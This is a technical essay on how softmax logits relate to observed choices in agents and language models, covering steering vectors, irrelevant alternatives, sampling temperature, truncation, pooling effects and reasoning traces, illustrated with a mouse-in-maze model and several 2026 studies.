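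Under the two assumptions, all of the target concept's tokens have positive growth rates and no other token does, so the concept's total probability rises at every strength. An experimenter who counted all joyful words would see the total keep increasing, even though the count for a single joyful word would probably rise and then fall.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then looked for the pattern in eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion. These included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They built steering vectors for twelve concepts, such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics, typically from 500 generated texts that expressed the concept and 500 generated from an empty prompt. For a given prompt, they plotted the probabilities of the tokens that were most likely under very strong steering. As steering grew stronger,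 most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. When the researchers steered early layers, the tokens with this pattern were less often related to the concept.

The results for whole concepts were less regular. A second language model judged whether each generated text expressed the concept, and the resulting curves followed the predicted S shape more often than not. Some exceptions came from the judge. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, for example, the judge classified texts with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced an early spike. More precise instructions to the judge greatly reduced the spike.

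These experiments support the theorem's prediction about the shape of the curves, but they are weaker evidence for its explanation. In a real network, several layers usually separate the steering vector from the logits, so a token's probability could also rise and fall because its own logit does. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the logits.

### Adding or removing an option

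Pairwise log-odds are reliable here because of a property that choice theorists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are available. Researchers usually trace it to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's work of 1959.

A softmax with fixed logits always satisfies this condition. If the mouse's logits are 0 for the cheese, 2 for the corner and 1 for staying, the odds that it chooses the corner over the cheese are 7.4 to 1. If an experimenter blocks the option to stay by deleting its logit, both remaining probabilities rise but the odds are still 7.4 to 1.

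The condition keeps the odds between any two actions fixed, but the odds between groups of actions can still change. For example, suppose a second route to the cheese opens, with the same logit as the first. This doubles the odds of reaching the cheese rather than the corner. A researcher might infer that the agent's drive toward the cheese has grown stronger, although the odds between any two existing routes are unchanged.

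A real network may also break the condition for pairs. Opening a new route changes the image that the mouse's network receives, and adding an option to a question changes a language model's input text. The network then recomputes all its logits, and the softmax doesn't guarantee that the differences between the old options' logits will stay the same. If those differences change, the new option has had a real effect on the logits.

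Buchanan and Foster measured such effects in twelve language models. Each question described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. They then added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk. They varied which portfolio carried which letter, to correct for any preference for a position.

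They read the logits directly for the seven models with public weights. For the other five, they used sampled choices or, with Google's model, the probabilities Google reports. Their index is 2/(1 + exp|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds between the two original portfolios when the third option is added. The index equals 1 when the third option has no effect on the odds and approaches 0 as the effect grows.

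No model reached an average index of 1. The averages ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, with 0.30 for GPT-4o, 0.50 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In a single comparison, an index of 0.92 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and an index of 0.12 means a factor of about 15. Two other wordings of the question changed the public models' indices somewhat, but Gemma 4 was never above 0.29 and Llama 3.1 8B was never below 0.84.

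The ranking of the models is harder to interpret, because a model with larger logit differences has more room for large changes. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one extra percentage point of expected return adds about 1.48 to a portfolio's logit in Gemma 4 and 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. The typical shift in Gemma 4 is therefore equivalent to roughly 1.8 points of return, and the much smaller logit shift in Llama 3.1 8B is equivalent to roughly 4. On that measure, Gemma 4, which had the worst score, was less sensitive to the irrelevant option than Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best.

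The scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models also contain sampling error, because they rest on 50 choices for each three-option question. Chance differences between samples would keep the index below 1 even if the underlying odds had not changed. The public models' scores don't have this sampling error, and those models also show clear violations.

The paper suggests that the violations are related to position bias, because several models with low scores also strongly favoured one letter when both portfolios were identical. The link is imperfect, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed the most extreme position bias possible and still scored 0.80.

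Training can change the size of the violations. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B further to make it nearly risk-neutral. When the training mainly matched the logit differences to that target, the index was 0.36. The index was 0.95 for a second version, whose training also penalised changes caused by position and by irrelevant options, and differed in other ways. Both versions used the same softmax, so the difference must come from how the networks computed their logits.

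## How does sampling temperature change conclusions about competing drives?

So far the mouse's temperature has been 1. At any other temperature, the sampler divides the logits, and therefore the pairwise log-odds, by T. Because the network computes the logits before this division, changing T for a single choice changes the behaviour but not the logits. Experimenters often accept a default temperature or pick one for convenience, but the temperature can determine whether the same logits look like a conflict between drives, a clear preference or an interaction.

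### Effects on the log-odds shrink as temperature rises

Suppose an intervention adds 2 to the mouse's cheese logit. It adds 2 to the log-odds of cheese against the corner at T = 1, but only 1 at T = 2, and 8 at T = 0.25. The interaction contrast adds and subtracts four log-odds, so it scales in the same way:

contrast in log-odds = (contrast in logits) / T.

The contrast in log-odds is the contrast in logits divided by T, so temperature changes its size but not its sign, and a contrast of zero stays zero at every temperature. For the mouse whose two interventions add an extra 0.5 to the cheese logit when both are present, the contrast in log-odds is 0.25 at T = 2 and 2 at T = 0.25. Two laboratories that tested this mouse at those temperatures would report interactions that differ by a factor of eight, and they would agree only after each multiplied its result by its own T.

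This rule covers pairwise log-odds, but not one-versus-rest log-odds when there are three or more actions. In the earlier example where one intervention raised the cheese logit and the other raised the corner logit, the one-versus-rest log-odds of staying had a contrast of 0.87 at T = 1. Dividing by T would predict 0.43 at T = 2 and 1.74 at T = 0.5, but the actual values are 0.24 and 2.65. Lowering T enlarges the logit differences and also makes the combined score of the rival actions behave more like the score of the highest-scoring one.

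### Temperature as the size of the noise

At T = 1, the softmax is equivalent to adding a Gumbel error to each logit and taking the highest total. At other temperatures, the agent compares

z + T × (Gumbel error),

because multiplying every total by T doesn't change which one is highest. Temperature is therefore the size of the noise relative to the logits. Each error has a standard deviation of about 1.28 × T. The corner's lead of 3 over the cheese is more than nine of these standard deviations at T = 0.25, and a little over half of one at T = 4.

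Choices identify only the ratio of the logit gap to the temperature T, so someone who sees only the choices can't tell a larger gap from a lower temperature. A mouse with logits of 1 and 4 at T = 1 has the same choice probabilities as a mouse with logits of 2 and 8 at T = 2. If one agent responds to an intervention twice as strongly as another on the log-odds scale, its drive may have changed twice as much, or its temperature may be half as high.

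Some comparisons do not require knowing the temperature. If one intervention adds twice as much to the log-odds as another in the same agent at the same temperature, it also adds twice as much to the logits, because T cancels from the ratio. Comparisons between agents are less reliable because an experimenter may not know or control T. For example, Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, set the temperature of three commercial models to 1 wherever the provider allowed it, but Claude Haiku 5.5 had to run at its default. The providers also did not disclose all of their sampler settings.

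The ambiguity can also produce a false interaction within a single experiment. Suppose the mouse starts at log-odds of −3 and the cheese intervention adds 2. The other intervention is unrelated to cheese or corners and only doubles the noise, which halves every log-odds. The log-odds are −3 with neither intervention, −1 with the cheese intervention, −1.5 with the other one and −0.5 with both, so the interaction contrast is −1. The cheese intervention seems half as strong when combined with the other one, although its effect on the cheese logit is the same.

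### The same pushes from T = 4 to greedy choice

At T = 1, the mouse in the first example had log-odds of −3, −1, −1 and +1. Here are the same logits at a range of temperatures:

| Temperature | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Contrast in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.321 | 0.438 | 0.562 | +0.007 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.378 | 0.622 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 | +0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.881 | +0.64 |
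| 0.25 | <0.001 | 0.018 | 0.982 | +0.95 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

At T = 4 the two interventions look independent. Under greedy choice they look like a logical AND, because the mouse goes to the cheese only when both are present. Pushes of 10 produced the same AND pattern earlier. A low temperature gives small pushes the same effect on the probabilities as large ones.

Under greedy choice, the logical rule that appears depends on the baseline. If the mouse starts at −1, the log-odds are −1 with no intervention, +1 with either one and +3 with both. The mouse then goes to the cheese whenever at least one intervention is present, which looks like an OR and gives a contrast of −1. If it starts at −5, the corner stays ahead even with both interventions, so they appear to have no effect.

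With two actions and additive pushes, temperature can't change the sign of the contrast in probability. That sign depends only on the sign of c and on whether u or v is larger in size, and temperature divides all three by the same positive number. When the logits do interact, the sign can change. The mouse in the earlier example starts at even odds, gains 2 from each intervention and gains an extra 0.5 from having both. Its contrast in probability is −0.27 at T = 1 and +0.01 at T = 4, so only the second matches the positive interaction in the logits.

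The contrast has the correct sign at a high temperature because the high temperature puts all four conditions near the middle of the sigmoid, where the curve is almost straight. But the experimenter would need about 36,000 visits in each condition to make a contrast of 0.01 twice as large as its standard error.

### Conflicted or single-minded

Sampling temperature can make an agent with the same logits look torn between two goals or committed to one, because people often read varied choices as a sign of inner conflict and consistent choices as a sign of a single goal. If the cheese logit is 1 higher than the corner logit, the mouse goes to the cheese 62% of the time at T = 2, 73% at T = 1 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. Someone who watched it for a thousand visits at T = 0.1 would probably never see it go to the corner and might conclude that it had no corner drive.

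Temperature can even change which outcome is more common. Suppose one route leads to the cheese, with a logit of 2, and ten routes lead to the corner, each with a logit of 1. The mouse ends up in the corner on 79% of visits at T = 1, but goes to the cheese on 85% of visits at T = 0.25.

Dividing by T never changes the order of the individual actions, so the cheese route is the most likely single route at both temperatures. The ten rival routes are equally likely, so together they have ten times the probability of any one of them at every temperature. The cheese route's lead of 1 makes it exp(1/T) times as likely as each rival. That factor is 2.7 at T = 1 and 55 at T = 0.25. It equals ten when T is 1/log(10), or about 0.43, and at that temperature the two outcomes are equally common. A researcher who judged the drives by which outcome was more common would conclude that the cheese drive was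 the stronger one below 0.43 and the weaker one above it.

### Truncation removes unlikely actions

Language-model samplers often combine temperature with truncation. *Top-k* truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Both methods set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale those of the kept tokens to sum to one. Keeping only one token is the same as greedy choice.

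Truncation multiplies the probabilities of the remaining actions by the same number, so it preserves their pairwise log-odds. An action that it removes has log-odds of minus infinity against those that remain. At T = 1, the mouse goes to the corner with probability 0.953 when neither intervention is present. A top-p threshold of 0.95 would keep only the corner and cut visits to the cheese from 4.7% to zero. The contrast in probability would fall from 0.24 to 0.19, and nobody could calculate the contrast in log-odds from the choices. With a threshold of 0.7, the probabilities of going to the cheese in the four conditions would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the mouse would follow an AND rule even at T = 1.

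Truncation can also turn a gradual effect into a jump. Suppose the logits are 0 for the cheese, 2 for the corner and 1 for staying, and the sampler keeps only the top two actions. An intervention that adds 0.9 to the cheese logit leaves the cheese in third place, so the mouse still never goes there. One that adds 1.1 moves the cheese ahead of staying, so the mouse goes to the cheese 29% of the time and never stays. The sampler creates this threshold, which could easily be mistaken for a property of the cheese drive.

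### Temperature at each step and temperature on a whole plan

Solving a maze takes many steps, and a written answer usually takes many tokens. Samplers apply the temperature at each step or token, which differs from applying it once to the whole sequence.

Suppose the mouse first turns left or right with equal probability at every temperature. At T = 1, after a left turn, it takes a path to the cheese with probability 0.70 and a single rival path with probability 0.30. After a right turn, it takes a path to the corner with probability 0.66 and each of 34 rival paths with probability 0.01. The plan "left, then cheese" therefore has a probability of 0.35, and "right, then corner" has a probability of 0.33.

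Setting T to 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them to add up to one. The cheese path's probability becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845, and the corner path's becomes 0.4356/(0.4356 + 34 × 0.0001), or 0.992. Once the first turn is included, the cheese plan has a probability of 0.42 and the corner plan 0.50, so their order has reversed.

If the sampler squared the probabilities of all 37 complete plans and rescaled them together, the cheese plan would still lead, 0.48 to 0.43. The agent would also turn left 57% of the time, because the probability of the plans that begin with a left turn is more concentrated in a few likely paths. Step-by-step sampling can't produce this shift because it chooses the first turn before considering the later paths. After each turn, it redistributes probability only among the paths still open. The corner path therefore gains probability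 when the alternatives to it are split into 34 unlikely paths, since squaring nearly eliminates them.

The greedy limit has the same problem. If the mouse turned right with probability 0.51 instead of 0.50, choosing greedily at each step would take it right and then to the corner, even though that plan is less likely at T = 1 (0.337) than the cheese plan (0.343).

Temperature therefore preserves the ranking of individual actions but can change the ranking of plans. The same problem arises in language models that reason before they answer. The sampler applies T to every token of the reasoning, and the network computes the answer's logits from an input that includes that reasoning, so changing T can change those logits. Log-odds scale with 1/T for the last token after a given piece of reasoning, but not necessarily for how often the model gives each answer overall.

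### What happened when researchers varied the temperature

If an agent chose between two options with a fixed pair of logits, its log-odds at a temperature of 0.5 would be half those at 0.25. Three 2026 studies that varied the temperature of language models bear on this prediction, although none tested it directly.

Foster's experiment comes closest, because its temperature sweep used single-token answers. The models played a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player, Row, wants to match the choice of the other, Column, who wants to avoid a match. Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. When Top meets Left, Row wins k times a base prize, where k is 2, 4 or 8. Every other payoff is one or two times the base prize. A larger k makes Top more tempting for Row, but in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, Row plays Top half the time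 for every k, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

Three models with public weights replied with only the letter that stood for their choice. Foster combined three values of k, three base prizes, two roles and 12 arrangements of letters and listing order into 216 prompts, and collected 40 valid replies to each prompt at each temperature kept. Foster planned to test seven temperatures from 0.25 to 2, with truncation switched off, but dropped a temperature if fewer than 95% of replies in a first batch were valid, and did not test higher ones. The results therefore stop at 1.25 for Qwen3.8 27B, 1.5 for Gemma 4 31B and 1 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

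The invalid replies show how a large number of weak options can together become more likely at a high temperature. The two letters compete with every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each had a logit 20 below that of a single leading letter. Together they would make up 0.02% of the replies at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. The effect in the experiment was smaller: 13% of Gemma 4's replies in the game were invalid at T = 2.

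In a second task, Foster told the models to choose a named letter with a stated probability, which took nine values from 1% to 99%. The table shows how the results changed from T = 0.25 to the highest temperature that each model passed.

| Model | Highest temperature | Average share of the less common choice in the game | Game prompts with at least 95% on one choice | Average error in the stated-probability task |
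|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1.25 | 9.3% → 31.4% | 122 → 2 | 17.6 → 9.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5 | 1.5% → 6.9% | 201 → 152 | 18.2 → 18.0 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1 | 18.4% → 36.1% | 75 → 0 | 36.7 → 29.8 points |

Choices became more mixed in all three models as temperature rose, as the softmax predicts. But the averages don't fit a single logit gap shared by every prompt. In Gemma 4, the less common choice had a 1.5% share at T = 0.25. With the same gap on every prompt, its share would have been 33% at T = 1.5, but it was 6.9%. The simplest explanation is that the gap differs between prompts, so choices become mixed on the few prompts with small gaps and remain nearly certain on most others. Foster's counts of one-sided prompts fit that explanation, but the study does not check whether the log-odds within each prompt scale with 1/T.

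In the game, a change in temperature can also look like a change in strategy. When k was 8, Qwen3.8's share of Top as Row fell from 77% at T = 0.25 to 65% at T = 1.25. This moved it closer to the equilibrium share of 50% and could suggest that the large prize influenced the model less. Gemma 4's share of Left as Column rose from 28% to 32% over its range of temperatures, moving further from the equilibrium share of 12.5%. Foster concludes that the added variation moves choices towards one half, whatever the equilibrium is. Qwen3.8's shift looks like better play only because the equilibrium share for Row is one half.

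No single temperature could correct the models in the stated-probability task, because their logit gaps were not proportional to the log-odds of the stated probabilities. At T = 1.25, Qwen3.8 chose the less likely letter 19.8% of the time when the two probabilities were unequal, fairly close to the 17.3% that the instructions implied. Its average error was still 9.5 points, slightly worse than the 9.1 points at T = 1. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter in 23,040 replies across six temperatures. If its logit gap were fixed, the gap would have to exceed about 10 to produce this result, even when the instructions gave the two letters probabilities of one third and two thirds. At every temperature, each of the three models chose letters at frequencies that differed significantly from at least five of the nine targets.

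### When temperature seems to make no difference

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied two influences on a language model's stated opinion: the opinion of the majority and the model's own bias. They showed a model a list of other agents, each with one of two opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. If m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, the model's probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

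P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

for most of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. This is the sigmoid again, with log-odds of 2β(m + h). The majority contributes 2βm and the bias contributes 2βh, so the fitted curve treats the two influences as additive on the log-odds.

The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. In the physics of magnets, where the formula comes from, β corresponds to an inverse temperature. If the model's logits were fixed for each value of m, β would likewise be inversely proportional to the sampling temperature T. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut β to a fifth of its value but leave h, a ratio of two effects, unchanged. With h = 0, the model would choose an opinion held by 70% of the other agents (m = 0.4) 92% of the time if β = 3, and 62% of the time if β = 0.6.

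De Marzo and colleagues ran this comparison for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B with three pairs of opinions, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The three curves overlapped closely, and β and h varied by less than the uncertainty of the estimates. They treat this as evidence that their results don't depend on the temperature.

Their main conclusion depends on that evidence. In their theory, a population of agents can get stuck on an opinion against its bias only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough. If β scaled with 1/T, a population with β = 2 at T = 0.2 would have β = 0.8 at T = 0.5 and could no longer get stuck, so the risk of getting stuck would depend partly on the sampling temperature.

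But the overlap also means that one softmax with fixed logits can't have produced these curves, and the researchers didn't test any explanation for it. Variation between prompts could plausibly explain it, because they gave the agents new random names and shuffled the list each time they asked. Suppose that, for one value of m, 70% of the shuffled lists gave the first opinion a logit lead of 2 and the other 30% gave the second opinion the same lead. The first opinion would win 70% of the choices at T = 0.1 and 69% at T = 0.5. The curve would then depend almost entirely on how often a shuffle favours each opinion, and very little on the sampler's randomness. Asking the same question many times at each temperature, with the names and list order fixed, would test this.

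Truncation may also have contributed, since the study's standard settings for both models included a top-p threshold of 0.95. But truncation alone can't explain the overlap. If a fixed pair of logits gave one opinion 70% of the choices at T = 0.1, it would give that opinion about 54% at T = 0.5, and a top-p threshold of 0.95 would change neither percentage. The replies were also longer than one token, so the sampler applied the temperature at several steps.

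The third study, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), used temperature as a benchmark for a different effect. The researchers asked models to choose between two countries on six traits, such as better vibes or higher life expectancy. They varied whether the model answered while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before it chose.

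For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons, or 37%. The researchers then repeated the experiment at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and found significant differences in 8 of 150 comparisons, or 5%, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold. By this measure, the task mattered more than the temperature for this model.

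However, the measure may miss the most likely effect of a higher temperature, which is to pull every pair of countries towards an even split. The measure combines the results for 105 pairs and detects shifts in a common direction. If one country's share fell from 90% to 75% in one pair and another's rose from 10% to 25% in a second pair, the two changes would tend to cancel. A result near the chance level is therefore good evidence that temperature did not systematically favour particular countries, but weak evidence that the choice frequencies stayed the same.

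The selection of the data also changes the effective temperature. Trhlik and colleagues asked each question in both orders and kept only the cases in which the same country won both times, about 80% of the total. Suppose the log-odds of country A against country B are d, and being listed first adds b. The odds that A wins both times rather than B are then

exp(d + b) × exp(d − b) = exp(2d),

provided the two answers are independent. The preference for a position cancels, which is the purpose of the procedure. But the log-odds double, exactly as they would if the experimenter had halved the temperature. With no position preference, a country that wins 70% of the individual choices wins 84% of the consistent ones, so the model looks more decided than its separate answers would suggest.

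## Can logit effects be recovered from observed choices?

Logit effects can be recovered in the simplest case, where the mouse chooses between two branches in a single maze at a known temperature T. An experimenter can count the mouse's choices in each of the four conditions, convert each frequency to log-odds and multiply by T. The interaction contrast of these numbers then estimates the contrast in the logits.

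Few experiments are that simple. Researchers usually combine many mazes or prompts, score tasks that take several choices, or let a model reason before it answers. In some conditions, the agent makes the same choice almost every time, which makes the log-odds hard to estimate. Each of these complications can create a false interaction or hide a real one, even after researchers convert choice rates to log-odds.

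### Pooling different situations

Suppose the mouse makes half its visits to a maze where the log-odds of cheese start at −3, and half to one where they start at +3. Two interventions each add 2 to the log-odds in both mazes, whether or not the other intervention is present. The experimenter doesn't record which maze each visit was in.

| Condition | Maze starting at −3 | Maze starting at +3 | Pooled frequency | Log-odds of the pooled frequency |
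|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Either one alone | 0.269 | 0.993 | 0.631 | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.731 | 0.999 | 0.865 | 1.86 |

From the pooled frequencies, each intervention seems to add 0.54 to the logit instead of 2. The contrast is 1.86 − 0.54 − 0.54 + 0, or +0.78, although it is zero in each maze. The second maze is saturated from the start, so nearly all of the change in the pooled frequency comes from the first maze, where the second intervention moves the logit across a steeper part of the curve than the first. With starting points of −7 and −1, the same two interventions would give a false contrast of −0.78.

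Statisticians call this problem *non-collapsibility*. A measure is collapsible if, when it has the same value in every subgroup, it also has that value in the pooled data, provided the treatment doesn't change the mix of subgroups. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), differences and ratios of probabilities are collapsible, but odds ratios are not. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, calls it well established that adjusting for a risk factor can change an odds ratio even without confounding, that is, when the compared groups were alike before treatment.

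*Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives a more extreme example. A treatment multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10, and the patients' baseline log-odds are spread evenly between −10 and 10. In the pooled data, the treatment multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. The treatment is randomised, and a larger sample would not change the result.

Their explanation uses the function that turns a patient's untreated probability into the treated one. For an intervention that adds 2 to the mouse's log-odds, a probability x becomes

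7.39x / (1 + 6.39x).

This curve bends downwards, so applying it to an average gives a higher result than averaging its values. A mouse that takes the cheese 50% of the time in every maze would go up to 88%. A mouse that takes it 5% of the time in one maze and 95% in another also averages 50%, but would go up to an average of only 63%.

The size of the distortion depends on how much the baselines vary. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), the baselines are −1.5 and +0.5, and pooling shrinks an effect of 1 on the log-odds only to 0.79. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) adds that the pooled value generally depends on the whole distribution of baselines, not just their average. Two laboratories could therefore test the same mouse in mazes with the same average baseline and still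 report different effects.

*Rothman diagrams* notes that non-collapsibility pulls a single effect towards zero but never past it. It can, however, reverse the sign of an interaction contrast. If the two interventions weakened each other by 0.5 in both of the mouse's mazes, the contrast in the pooled log-odds would still be positive, at 0.38.

An experimenter can't detect the problem from pooled frequencies alone, because a mouse in a single maze, with a baseline of 0, separate effects of 0.54 and a true interaction of 0.78, would produce the same three pooled frequencies. The experimenter has to know which maze each visit came from.

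With that record, one remedy is to calculate the contrast within each maze and average the results. Another is to fit a single logistic regression in which each maze has its own baseline but the interventions have the same effects in all of them. Separate baselines make the estimated effects too large when each maze has only a few visits. In that case it is safer to treat the baselines as draws from a common distribution and estimate its spread.

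Accounting for the situation usually increases an effect's standard error. But Daniel and colleagues explain that it also moves the estimate away from zero by more than enough to compensate, so a test for the effect gains power. They also describe how to convert a within-situation effect into a pooled one. The experimenter uses the fitted model to predict each case's probability with and without the treatment, averages each set of predictions, and compares the averages. This makes it possible to compare within-maze results with a study that published only pooled frequencies.

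### Shares near one half without any randomness

Foster found an extreme form of this problem in the matching-pennies experiment. Each version of the game came in 12 prompt variants with different letters and listing orders. Three models with public weights each gave 40 valid replies to each variant, and three commercial models each gave 10. Across the three base prizes, this gives 1,440 replies per public-weight model and 360 per commercial model for each role and each size of Row's large prize.

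When the prize multiplier k was 2, Row's two actions were equally attractive, and all six models chose Top about half the time after reasoning. This was because they almost always chose whichever action came first in the prompt, and Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts. Gemma 4 chose the first action in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432. The commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360.

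Balancing the listing order cancels out any position preference in the average choice frequency, but the log-odds of that average can still be misleading. For example, when Gemma 4 answered immediately as Row with a base prize of $100, raising k from 4 to 8 moved the pooled share of Top from 50.0% to 92.3%, which would be an effect of about 2.5 on the log-odds.

In the separate variants, however, Gemma 4 chose Top at k = 4 in every reply when the prompt listed it first and in none when the prompt listed it second. At k = 8, it still chose Top every time when Top was listed first, and it switched from never choosing Top to always choosing it in four of the six variants that listed Top second. Forty identical replies rule out a rate above about 7% for the other choice, at 95% confidence, so the log-odds of choosing Top in those four variants probably rose by at least 5. In the six variants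 that listed Top first, the share was 100% at both values of k, so the replies don't show how large the effect was.

For the immediate answers at k = 4 and k = 8, Foster tested whether the 12 variants could share a single choice probability and rejected that hypothesis in 35 of 36 combinations of model, role, prize and k.

### Outcomes that need several choices

Experimenters often record only whether an agent completed a task. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese only if it makes five correct turns. At each turn the log-odds of turning correctly are −2, and each intervention adds 2. With these values, the contrast in the probability of a single choice was exactly zero.

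| Condition | One correct turn | Five correct turns | At least one correct turn in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.119 | 0.00002 | 0.470 |
| Either one alone | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.969 |
| Both | 0.881 | 0.530 | 0.99998 |
| **Interaction contrast** | **0** | **+0.47** | **−0.47** |

The mouse almost never reaches the cheese with one intervention but reaches it on more than half of its visits with both, so the interventions seem to depend on each other. If only one of the five turns had to be correct, they would seem to be substitutes. A safety test that records whether a model takes a forbidden action at least once in a long session is like this second case, because a single action is enough.

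Converting the completion rates to log-odds doesn't recover the independent effects. For five correct turns, the log-odds are about −10.6, −3.4, −3.4 and +0.1, and their contrast is −3.6. The interventions seem to weaken each other on this scale, though they seemed to strengthen each other when measured in probabilities, and they are still independent at each turn.

If all five turns are independent and have the same probability of success, the fifth root of the completion rate gives that probability, and the false interaction disappears. But the experimenter has to know the number of turns. Assuming four instead of five would still leave a contrast of −0.18 in the log-odds. If the probability differs between turns, no single root is correct, and the experimenter has to record every choice separately.

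Even separate records can mislead if the mazes differ. Suppose the mouse faces two turns in each of the mazes with baselines of −3 and +3, and both turns in a maze have the same log-odds. When visits to both mazes are pooled, the second turn is correct in 91% of those with a correct first turn if there is no intervention, and in 84% if there is one. The intervention seems to make a correct second turn less likely, although it adds 2 to the log-odds of that turn in both mazes.

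This happens because the first turn filters which visits reach the second. Without the intervention, 95% of the visits that reach the second turn are in the easy maze. With the intervention, more visits to the hard maze get that far, so the easy maze's share falls to 79%. The apparent effect changes sign here because the intervention has altered the mix of situations at the second turn. Comparing visits with the same maze and the same earlier turns avoids the error.

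### Reasoning before the answer

When a language model reasons before it answers, the logits of the answer depend on the text it has just written, often called a *trace*. The overall frequency of an answer is therefore an average:

P(answer) = sum over traces of P(trace) × P(answer given that trace).

Suppose the mouse could reason in this way. In 70% of its traces it argues for the cheese and ends with log-odds of +8, and in 30% it argues for the corner and ends with −8. It takes the cheese on 70% of its visits, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. No trace has log-odds near 0.85, because the mouse's choice is almost certain once it has written its argument. Its choice varies between visits mostly because it writes different arguments.

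A logit at the answer token measures how strongly a particular trace leads to a particular answer. It can change a lot while barely changing behaviour. If an intervention adds 2 to the cheese logit at the end of every trace, the mouse chooses cheese less than 0.1 percentage points more often. An intervention that raises the share of cheese arguments from 70% to 90% makes the mouse choose cheese 20 percentage points more often, but an experimenter who fed the mouse the same stored trace with and without the intervention might see no change in the logits.

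Averaging the answer logits over freshly sampled traces creates another problem. If s is the share of traces that argue for cheese, the average log-odds at the answer are 16s − 8, so their interaction contrast is 16 times the contrast in s. Suppose two interventions act additively on the logits of an early choice that settles the argument, so that s takes the values from the mouse's first example: 0.047, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.731. The average answer logits then show an interaction of +3.8, because s is a probability and depends nonlinearly on the logits of the early choice.

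The replies Foster studied suggest that language models do something similar. As Column with k = 4 and a base prize of $100, Gemma 4 chose Left in 19% of its reasoned replies. The rate didn't differ significantly between the 12 variants, so this time the variation arose within each prompt. Foster read ten of its Column replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8, five for each choice. Gemma 4 calculated the equilibrium correctly in all ten. In the five that chose Right, it predicted that the opponent would go for the large prize and cited Right's larger weight in the equilibrium. In the five that chose Left, it concluded that both actions would earn it the same amount and used the players' joint earnings to break the tie.

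Foster didn't measure the logits of the final letter. But after a paragraph that argues for Left, the letter for Left is probably close to certain, and the model had already chosen its answer when it chose between the two arguments.

Resampling can locate where this happens. The experimenter keeps a trace up to some sentence, samples many continuations from there, and records how often each answer follows. If 70% of the continuations sampled before a sentence end in cheese, and 99% of those sampled after it do, that sentence largely determined the answer. The experimenter can then measure the interventions' effects on the logits at that point. This is easiest when a few alternative tokens separate the two arguments. If thousands of different wordings lead to each argument, the experimenter must again compare groups of sequences, whose log-odds need not be additive.

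When an agent answers immediately, one reading of the logits can replace thousands of samples, but access to the answer probabilities saves little sampling when the agent reasons first. Each reasoning trace supplies one probability close to 0 or 1, so 500 traces with probabilities are hardly more informative than 500 traces with only the final letters.

### How many samples the log-odds need

Sampling error is largest on the log-odds scale where choices are almost certain. If the experimenter observes n independent visits in one condition, the frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The log-odds change by 1/(p(1 − p)) for each unit of change in p, so their standard error is approximately

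1 / √(n p(1 − p)).

The four conditions are independent samples, so the variances of their estimated logits add. The standard error of the interaction contrast is the square root of the sum of 1/(n p(1 − p)) over the four conditions.

With 500 visits in each condition, the standard error of the estimated interaction is about 0.18 if all four probabilities are near 0.5, and about 0.64 if they are all near 0.98. An interaction of 0.5 on the logits would be almost three standard errors from zero in the first case and less than one in the second. In the second case, the experimenter would need about 6,400 visits per condition to reduce the standard error to 0.18.

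The reason is easier to see in an equivalent form of the formula, where each condition adds to the variance one divided by its number of cheese visits plus one divided by its number of corner visits. At 98%, 500 visits include 490 to the cheese and only 10 to the corner, and those 10 account for nearly all of that condition's variance. In the mouse's first example, with probabilities of 0.047, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.731, the standard error is 0.27, and more than half of the variance comes from the baseline condition.

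These standard errors describe uncertainty about the mazes or prompts tested. If the conclusion is meant to cover new prompts, 40 replies to each of 12 prompts are not equivalent to one reply to each of 480 prompts. Foster therefore clustered the standard errors by variant when estimating the response to the prize, and used a bootstrap method suited to so few clusters.

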